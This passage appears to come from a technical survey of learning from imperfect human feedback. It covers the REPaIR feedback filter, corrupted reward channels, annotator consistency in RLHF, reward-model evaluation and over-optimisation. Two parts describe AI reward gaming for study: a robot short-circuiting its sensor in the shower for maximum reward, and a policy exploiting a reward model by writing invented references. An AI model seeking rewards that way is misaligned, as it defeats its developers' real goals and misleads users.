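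Suppose the stored returns range from −110 to 90, and the best return for a move is 50. The rescaled value is (50 + 110) / (90 + 110) = 0.80. A positive signal for this move therefore has a trust of 0.80, and a negative one has 0.20.

What happens next depends on the thresholds, which Kessler Faulkner and colleagues set separately for three learners. One is policy shaping, and the other two combine rewards with TAMER, which learns to predict the teacher's feedback. With probability p, TAMER-P takes the action with the best predicted feedback, and otherwise the agent chooses as usual. TAMER-W multiplies each action's predicted feedback by a weight w and adds the result to that action's Q-value before choosing.

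The thresholds are 0.05 and 0.35 for policy shaping, 0.05 and 0.85 for TAMER-P, and 0 and 0.95 for TAMER-W. All three methods therefore discard the negative signal in the example, and only policy shaping keeps the positive one. The table gives the thresholds as best returns for this example.

| Learner | Keeps "good" | Reverses "good" | Keeps "bad" | Reverses "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy shaping | −40 or more | −100 or less | 20 or less | 80 or more |
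| TAMER-P | 60 or more | −100 or less | −80 or less | 80 or more |
| TAMER-W | 80 or more | −110 | −100 or less | 90 |

For moves with a best return between −40 and 20, policy shaping keeps either verdict, so REPaIR doesn't filter anything there.

The published formula is ambiguous when a move has received both "good" and "bad" signals. Step 2 stores a separate best return for each signal, but the trust formula doesn't include the signal. Suppose a move received "good" in an episode with a return of 90 and "bad" in one with a return of −110. If each signal has its own record, both have a trust of 1 and the agent keeps both. But if they share a record, the best return is 90, so the agent reverses the "bad". A programmer also has to choose a default for the first episode, when all the stored returns are equal and the formula divides zero by zero.

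### Sorting objects into bins

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR on a simulated task in which an agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then declare the task finished. The agent had sixteen objects and could add or remove one at a time. It earned 100 points for finishing correctly, lost 10 for finishing incorrectly or reaching the limit of 100 actions, and lost 1 for every other action. The best possible return was therefore 94, from six placements and a correct finish.

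A simulated teacher approved of moves that brought a bin closer to the right number. The experimenters made this feedback correct in a randomly chosen share of states and wrong in the rest, varying the share from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. They measured the area under the learning curve over 100 episodes and averaged 30 trials at each level.

With REPaIR, every learner used a trust setting (C, p or w) of 0.8. Without it, each learner ran with ten settings between 0 and 1. The table shows how many of these ten performed significantly worse than REPaIR, about the same, or significantly better.

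| States with correct feedback | TAMER-P | TAMER-W | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 1 / 2 | 5 / 1 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 2 / 1 | 6 / 4 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 2 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 2 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 4 / 3 | 5 / 3 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 2 / 5 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 6 / 1 / 3 |

The paper's headline result is that REPaIR matched or beat the original learner at five of the six quality levels for TAMER-P (83.33%), five for TAMER-W (83.33%) and all six for policy shaping (100%). A level counts towards these totals if REPaIR did at least as well as most of the ten settings, which is a lenient standard. With TAMER-P at the 60% and 80% levels, REPaIR beat none of the settings and lost to four, but both levels count in its favour because it tied with the other six.

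Half of the ten values of C were below 0.5, which made policy shaping treat praise as criticism. Few designers would choose such a value for a teacher they expect to be right 80% of the time. REPaIR beat exactly five settings at that accuracy, and they may well have been these five.

An agent with no teacher is a more informative baseline for REPaIR. With policy shaping and TAMER-W, REPaIR beat this baseline when at least 60% of states had correct feedback, and with TAMER-P when at least 80% did. At lower levels, its advantage over agents that trusted the feedback came mostly from avoiding the damage of bad feedback. REPaIR didn't beat the baseline when all the feedback was wrong, so its reversal rule seems to have recovered little of the information in that feedback.

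REPaIR worked best when its trust setting matched the true quality of the feedback. The designer rarely knows a teacher's reliability in advance, but a single setting did reasonably well across the whole range of feedback quality. The thresholds depended on the task and the learner but not on feedback quality, so the designer still has to tune them.

### Grasping a cup

In the second experiment, a robot arm had to find and grasp a cup by moving its gripper over a 4 by 4 grid. It earned 100 points for a successful grasp, lost 10 for a failed grasp or for reaching the 16-action limit, and lost 1 for every other action. The reward was reliable because the gripper could close completely only if it had missed the cup.

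A camera system gave the feedback instead of a person. It gave approval when it detected the gripper moving closer to the cup and disapproval otherwise. In early tests, the gripper completely hid the cup from the camera in 25% of positions and partly hid it in another 12.5%, so the system sometimes gave disapproval for good moves. REPaIR was designed for errors like these, which, unlike random errors, recurred whenever the arm returned to the same place.

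Over 40 episodes, the average area under the learning curve was 1,788.3 for policy shaping with REPaIR, 1,680.2 with C = 0.8 alone and 1,026.7 with C = 0.2 alone. Each average came from only five runs, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The experiment shows that REPaIR can run on a real robot, but it is very weak evidence that the filter helped. The experimenters used stricter thresholds than they had for policy shaping in the simulation, 0 and 0.95 instead of 0.05 and 0.35.

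### Bad moves in good episodes

REPaIR reasonably assumes that a move can't be disastrous if it was part of a successful episode, but such a move can still be wasteful. Suppose the agent puts three objects in the first bin, takes one out, then fills both bins correctly and finishes. The teacher rightly presses "bad" when the agent takes the object out. The episode has eight moves before the finish and a return of 92. If the stored returns range from −110 to 94, trust in her signal is 1 − 202/204 = 0.01. With the thresholds for policy shaping or TAMER-P, REPaIR turns her criticism into praise.

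Any change to perfect feedback makes it worse, and REPaIR is especially likely to reverse correct criticism of small mistakes. This may help explain why REPaIR often made TAMER worse when the feedback was perfect.

Chance makes the problem worse because a stored best return never goes down. If a reckless move leads to a win 5% of the time, the probability of at least one win is 64% after 20 attempts and 95% after 60. After the first win, praise for the move is highly trusted, however often the move fails. Using the average return would reduce the effect of luck, but the average would include early episodes in which good moves failed because the agent didn't yet know what to do next.

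The opposite error, keeping wrong feedback, is also possible. In the bin task, finishing immediately with both bins empty loses 10 points, while wandering until time runs out loses about 110. If the stored returns range from −110 to 90, a "good" for finishing immediately has a trust of 0.5, and policy shaping keeps that feedback.

REPaIR also puts the reward's goal ahead of the teacher's. If a cautious teacher presses "bad" for a risky move in a winning game, REPaIR could change that to positive feedback. The designer therefore needs a reward that is complete as well as correct, but people often collect feedback because they can't write one.

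### When the reward may be wrong too

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what an agent can learn if it can't trust its reward. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but a corruption function may change the reward the agent observes. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

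Everitt and colleagues prove that if rewards can be corrupted in any way whatsoever, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same limit for an agent that knows nothing about the reward. Here it arises because each possible world has a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, but corruption makes the observed rewards identical. An agent that does well in one world therefore does badly in the other. The shower robot could decide to bake cakes instead, but it cannot know whether the reward for cakes is the false one.

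Limiting the corruption doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues consider worlds where the agent can reach any state and stay there, at least half of the states are worth 0.5 or more, and only two rewards are false. The agent settles on the state that looks best, but in one possible world that state is the worst and the one that looks worst is the best. If 100 states might be corrupt, the agent earns 0.99 points less per step than one that knows the true rewards. This happens even if the agent knows that rewards may be corrupt and tries to maximise the true reward.

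Learning about a state from somewhere else helps. For example, the robot could leave the shower and ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower was a good idea. If at most q of the places from which the agent can observe rewards are corrupt, it can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a place known to be safe, or from more than 2q places. With q = 2, five places are enough, because at least three observations are correct and a majority vote gives the right answer.

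This supports asking a teacher to judge recordings later, under different conditions, if the errors came from a faulty camera or a poor view. Judging recordings doesn't help if she misunderstands the task, because she will make the same mistake from any view. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a supervisor's misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

An agent can also reduce the damage without finding out which rewards are false. It picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of choosing the state with the highest. This limits the average loss to about 0.06 points per step if 0.1% of states are corrupt, and to 0.19 if 1% are. The guarantee holds only if the agent has many good states to choose from and can stay in one.

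### Later methods

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021) adds algorithms that use feedback from teachers with short attention spans while they are present. Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz returned to the problem of wrong signals in *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback* (2023). Erskine and colleagues' 2025 method also uses the game's rewards as evidence about the teacher, but it estimates one reliability for each person instead of grading each move separately.

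*GAINS* (2026) deals with a different signal, in which a person takes control of a robot when she thinks it needs help. People intervene inconsistently, partly because they get tired and partly because the robot makes decisions too quickly for them to step in at exactly the same point each time. The method models the decision to intervene as partly random and dependent on what has happened so far, but it doesn't need an explicit estimate of how inconsistent the person is.

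GAINS learns the distribution of each action's possible returns, not just the average, and uses it to explore pessimistically. If one action returned 90 or −110 with equal probability and another always returned −10, both would have the same average, but a pessimistic agent would prefer the second. REPaIR's trust score, which keeps only the best return, would favour the first. Choosing actions pessimistically can make a robot less vulnerable to inconsistent help, but it does not identify which interventions were mistakes.

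## Judging preference labels for language models

When the learner is a language model, annotators judge text instead of moves in a game. They pick the better of two answers to a prompt, or score each answer on a scale. Training a language model through a reward model in this way is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Labels on text are harder to check than button presses. A Pac-Man teacher sees the same few situations repeatedly, but an annotator may give only a few dozen labels, each about a different text. Many of the questions also have no correct answer. The policy learns from a reward model trained on the labels, so it can turn out badly even if every label was right.

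### Screening and monitoring annotators

Outsiders can learn little about how well screening works, because major papers on RLHF rarely report how much annotators agreed, as Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) note in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They describe in detail their own procedure for rating AI answers to mental-health questions. They chose three certified psychiatrists with different specialisms and gave them a written description of every point on every scale. In a 90-minute session, the psychiatrists practised on sample answers and discussed their differences. They then rated the answers alone, without knowing which model had written each one.

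Developers can also avoid disputed questions altogether. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *RewardBench 2*, a test for reward models in which most questions have one right answer and three wrong ones. For factual questions, they kept a label only if two language models independently agreed on it. For instructions such as avoiding a certain letter, they used a program to check the answers, and for maths they verified every item by hand. These methods produce dependable labels, but only for questions that have a right answer.

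For other questions, *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing each annotator 5–8% of their items twice, at least 20 items apart. In its example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. It suggests at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank careful annotators. If an annotator gives the same answer on 80% of repeats, the standard error of that estimate is 9 percentage points with 20 repeats and 4 with 100. An annotator who labels only 50 items would see about three of them twice, which is too few to show much about their consistency.

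Annotators' personal characteristics can't replace repeated items as a way to measure their consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency from the age, education, politics and psychological traits of 97 annotators, but these explained almost none of it.

### Labels without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't express a preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers. People dislike admitting that they have no opinion, so they make one up, and an annotator who has to score a chatbot's greeting may do the same.

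The paper proposes four checks: repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and asking about related items. It applies them to two collections of human ratings. In PRISM, people scored answers from language models, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how harmful prompts were.

PRISM contained 44 cases in which someone gave the same answer to the same prompt two scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four kinds:

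| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | She forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The task was unclear or she misread it | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
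| Genuine preference | She has a real view, but not yet a firm one | Train on it | 1 |

One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A stable preference is hard to reconcile with those scores. But the researchers chose the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the table doesn't show how common each kind is among all labels. They also distinguished non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether the text gave people anything to have a view about, so their finding that all the inconsistent scores for generic content were non-attitudes is nearly true by definition.

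The PluriHarms analysis used seven pairs of similar prompts. In three of the pairs, both prompts made the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings for these pairs were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a rewording of it at 0. The paper also gives a higher overall inconsistency rate of 36%, but this includes the other four pairs, in which one prompt was meant to be more harmful, so some difference in ratings was justified.

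### What filtering inconsistent annotators does

The paper's details support a weaker conclusion than its claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

The 13 points are the average gap between two halves of the annotators, with the more consistent half rating prompts 13.19 points more harmful than the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by half the gap, about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority for 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The paper doesn't show how these counts lead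 to 18.6%.

The measure of inconsistency compares an annotator's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, rather than repeated ratings of the same prompt. It divides the variance of those ratings by the variance of a random selection of her ratings. An annotator who scores every privacy prompt between 90 and 100 looks very consistent, while one who gives a mild privacy question 20 and a serious one 80 looks much less so, although she may just be distinguishing between them. This could partly explain why annotators with low inconsistency gave higher ratings, since scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary.

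Even so, a developer who filters annotators by this measure will get stricter harm labels, whether or not the excluded annotators judged worse. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves the reward model.

### Disagreement that reflects different values

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call a prompt harmful. Perhaps those 60 firmly believe it is and the other 40 firmly believe it isn't, or perhaps nobody has a settled view and each person says "harmful" with a probability of 0.6. One label per person looks the same in both cases, but the developer can tell them apart by asking everyone again. In the first case, everyone will give the same label again. In the second, each person will do so with a probability of only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The 40 dissenting labels in the first case are information about what people value, which a majority vote discards.

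Jafari and colleagues think their psychiatrists were like the first group. The three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models on eight five-point scales, including empathy, correctness and how clearly an answer stated the limits of what an AI can do. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variance in ratings comes from real differences between answers, was 0.27 overall. It ranged from 0.09 for the scale about limits to 0.30 for active listening. Researchers conventionally call values below 0.40 poor.

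Interviews suggested why the ratings differed. One psychiatrist scored an answer highly on limits only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, so she gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. She gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that he gave a 4. Those scores average to 3, and a reward model trained on the average will learn a policy on disclaimers that neither psychiatrist holds.

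This is good evidence that experts can disagree for reasons they can explain, but weaker evidence about how unreliable preference labels are. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed with themselves. A low intraclass correlation can also mean that the answers were similar in quality. If raters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the answers' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25) = 0.26. If the true scores instead have a standard deviation of 1 point, the same raters would produce a correlation of 0.80.

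Comparisons would also have removed some of the disagreement. If a lenient rater scores two answers 5 and 4 and a strict rater scores them 3 and 2, the raters differ by two points on each answer, but both prefer the first.

Two of the paper's other claims are less secure. According to the abstract, disagreement was greatest about suicide and self-harm, but the average deviation was slightly larger for answers that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602 points, against 0.598 for suicidal thoughts). The paper also describes a 5 on its harm scales as the best score in one place and as the most harmful in another. The strictest psychiatrist averaged above 4.7 on these scales, so it is unclear whether she found the answers very dangerous or very safe.

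Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, keeping the ratings from different approaches separate, and sending the most disputed cases for human review. Repeating items would also be useful, because it would show which disputes are between people with stable views. Neither check detects annotators who read the instructions differently, since someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean comforting can both be consistent.

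### Users as annotators

Chatbots sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. Users know what they wanted, but nobody pays them to choose carefully, and the company can't hide test questions among prompts that users write themselves.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose to generate the two answers with two models, one stronger than the other. Suppose careful users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, and a particular user pays attention to a share η of her choices and picks at random otherwise. She then chooses the stronger model with probability

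½ + η(μ − ½)

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user should pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user who clicks at random should pick it about 25 times. An algorithm similar to Dawid–Skene estimates how attentiveness varies across users and then how attentive each user is.

The choices alone don't determine η. A user with η = 1 and μ = 0.6 picks the stronger model 60% of the time, and so does one with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen expert labels.

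They tested the method on 400 simulated users, with a reward model supplying the attentive choices. Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points in all four main comparisons. Filtering did not help when both answers came from the same model, as the formula predicts.

No real users took part, and the assumption that μ is the same for everyone may not hold for them. A careful user who likes short, plain answers might choose the weaker model half the time. The method would classify her choices as random and discard her labels, so it could remove people whose tastes differ from the majority's.

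### Does an accurate reward model produce a good policy?

Developers usually test a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the answer people preferred higher than the other. If accuracy predicted the quality of the trained policy, measuring it could save developers the work of training and testing a policy.

In the first of two tests, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling, in which a language model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. Accuracy on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven tasks, so it explained about three quarters of the variation.

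They then trained a language model with 17 reward models using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Here accuracy was much less useful. It helped identify the worst reward models, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because they had a different base model from the policy. Performance also dropped if the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

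The PPO results probably understate how badly training can go wrong, because Malik and colleagues report the best version of each policy during training, which hides any later decline.

*R-Align* (2026) found an even weaker link for reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On the HelpSteer3 comparisons, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.366 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.947. However, the reward models' accuracies all fell between about 73% and 76%, which is too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much. The result shows that accuracy doesn't separate similar reward models, but it may still help identify bad ones. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a benchmark built around individual users' preferences predicts both best-of-N and PPO results better than other benchmarks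 do.

The link is weak partly because accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) examines why more accurate reward models don't always lead to better policies, and Malik and colleagues cite its finding that the spread of scores matters too. Suppose one reward model scores two answers at 0 and 1, and another scores them at 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the answers correctly, but in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the second model's training signal towards the better answer is only a hundredth as strong.

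### Mistakes that help the policy

A wrong score can even be useful. In the simplest model in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), the pressure to produce an answer more often equals the answer's current probability times its advantage. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the policy's average reward.

Suppose a policy gives a bad answer 69% of the time, a mediocre one 30% and an excellent one 1%, and their true rewards are 0, 0.6 and 1, for an average of 0.19. The pressure towards an answer is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.30 × 0.41 = 0.123 for the mediocre answer but only 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.008 for the excellent one. The policy therefore drifts towards the mediocre answer, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the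 mediocre answer a reward of 0, the average falls to 0.01. The pressure towards the mediocre answer becomes slightly negative and the pressure towards the excellent one rises to 0.0099, so the mistake makes the policy improve faster in the long run.

The proof covers a simplified policy that responds to a single prompt. When Shang and colleagues applied the idea to real language models, accuracy measures that accounted for each mistake's harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

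An annotator who is unfairly harsh on mediocre answers might train a better model than one who judges them correctly, but the same harshness might do harm with a different starting model.

### Comparing reward functions directly

A developer can also compare two reward functions without training a policy. This is difficult because functions that assign very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, as with the potentials in the bicycle example. Gleave and others solved this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

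EPIC first puts each reward function into a standard form. If there is no discounting and the reward depends only on the move from s to s′, the standard form is

R(s, s′) + (average reward for moves out of s′) − (average reward for moves out of s) − (average reward for all moves)

Potential-based shaping adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term, the average potential minus Φ(s′) to the second, and Φ(s) minus the average potential to the third. These changes sum to zero.

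EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen range of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 if the functions differ only by shaping and a positive scale and 1 if they are exact opposites.

In a world with two places, A and B, one reward function gives 4 points for going from A to B and nothing for any other move. Another gives 1 point for going from A to B and 3 for coming back. A round trip earns 4 points under both. In standard form, both functions give 1 for each trip between A and B and −1 for staying put, so the EPIC distance between them is 0. Their raw rewards for the four possible moves (including staying put) have a correlation of 0, so comparing those would make the functions seem unrelated.

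For a language model that answers one prompt at a time, two reward models can be compared by subtracting each one's average score for each prompt and then calculating the correlation. The subtraction removes any amount added equally to all the answers to a prompt. For example, one reward model might score two answers to a first prompt at 5 and 3 and two answers to a second at 1 and −1, while another scores the first pair at 1 and −1 and the second at 5 and 3. The correlation between their raw scores is −0.6. After the averages are subtracted, it is 1, and a language model would learn the same preferences from either.

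Judging labels against the truth in this way requires a true reward function, which rarely exists for text. The developer can still fit separate reward models to labels from two groups of annotators and measure the distance between the models. If the distance is close to zero, the groups' disagreements have little effect on the reward. But the distance depends on which answers the developer includes, and a trained policy may produce answers unlike any of them.

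### A bad policy from good labels

Training a policy amounts to searching for high-scoring answers, so it tends to find those that the reward model overrates. In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues give this as the reason for adding a penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model. With a penalty of strength τ, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by e^(score/τ), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

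Suppose the starting model writes ordinary answers 90% of the time, good ones 9.9% and answers with convincing but invented references 0.1%. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 2 and 6 because its training data included almost no invented references.

| Strength of penalty (τ) | Ordinary | Good | Invented references | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
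| Before training | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 75.7% | 22.6% | 1.7% | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 44.2% | 35.9% | 19.8% | 1.91 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 5.84 | −0.93 |

As the penalty weakens, the average score keeps rising, but the true value rises and then collapses, which is called over-optimisation. This could happen even if the annotators labelled every comparison correctly, because in a random sample of 1,000 comparisons between the starting model's answers, only about two would pair an answer with invented references against one without. The usual tests would also have missed the problem, because the reward model misranks only those two comparisons in 1,000, and its scores for the starting model's answers have a correlation of 0.92 with the true values.

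Best-of-16 sampling is much safer here, because the reward model can select an answer with invented references only if one of the 16 has them, which happens 1.6% of the time. This may partly explain why accuracy predicted best-of-16 results better than PPO results in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

Limited training also offers some protection. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores for sufficiently rare answers hardly affect the policy over a given length of training. But the longer training lasts, the rarer those answers have to be, and the frequency below which the proof applies shrinks exponentially.

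### Finding out what went wrong

If a trained policy is bad, the cause may be wrong labels, a reward model that failed to learn from right ones, or over-optimisation. A developer can distinguish them with a few comparisons, using a small group of careful annotators as the reference:

1. Check whether the reward model's average score rose during training. If it didn't, the policy failed to learn, and the problem may be in the training settings.
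2. Have the careful annotators relabel a random sample of the original comparisons without seeing the first labels, and measure how often the two agree.
3. Have them label new pairs of answers from the starting model, and measure how often the reward model agrees.
4. Have them do the same for pairs that set an answer from the trained policy against one from the starting model.

The figures below are invented to show the typical patterns.

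| Main cause | Original labels | Reward model, starting model's answers | Reward model, trained policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label error | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model error | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| Over-optimisation | 95% | 90% | 40% |

With 200 pairs in each step, the standard errors are at most 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell these patterns apart, though real results may be less clear. If the labelling mistakes are random, a reward model can average them out and match the careful annotators' choices more often than the original labels do. If the mistakes come from a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, the reward model will learn that bias, and the policy may then exaggerate it.

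Changing one thing at a time gives stronger evidence. To test for label error, the developer can correct the labels and refit the same kind of reward model. An influence calculation can help choose which labels to check first, but the sample in step 2 has to be random. To test for model error, he can keep the labels and change the reward model, for instance by building it from the same base model as the policy. To test for over-optimisation, he can ask the careful annotators to judge versions of the policy saved during training. If an early version beats both the starting model and the final one while the reward model's score keeps rising, the final policy is over-optimised.

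The careful annotators must also share a standard. If they were the three psychiatrists, the original labels might agree with one 90% of the time and with another 50% of the time. Averaging these figures would make a difference in values look like label error, so it is better to calculate each column separately for each annotator.
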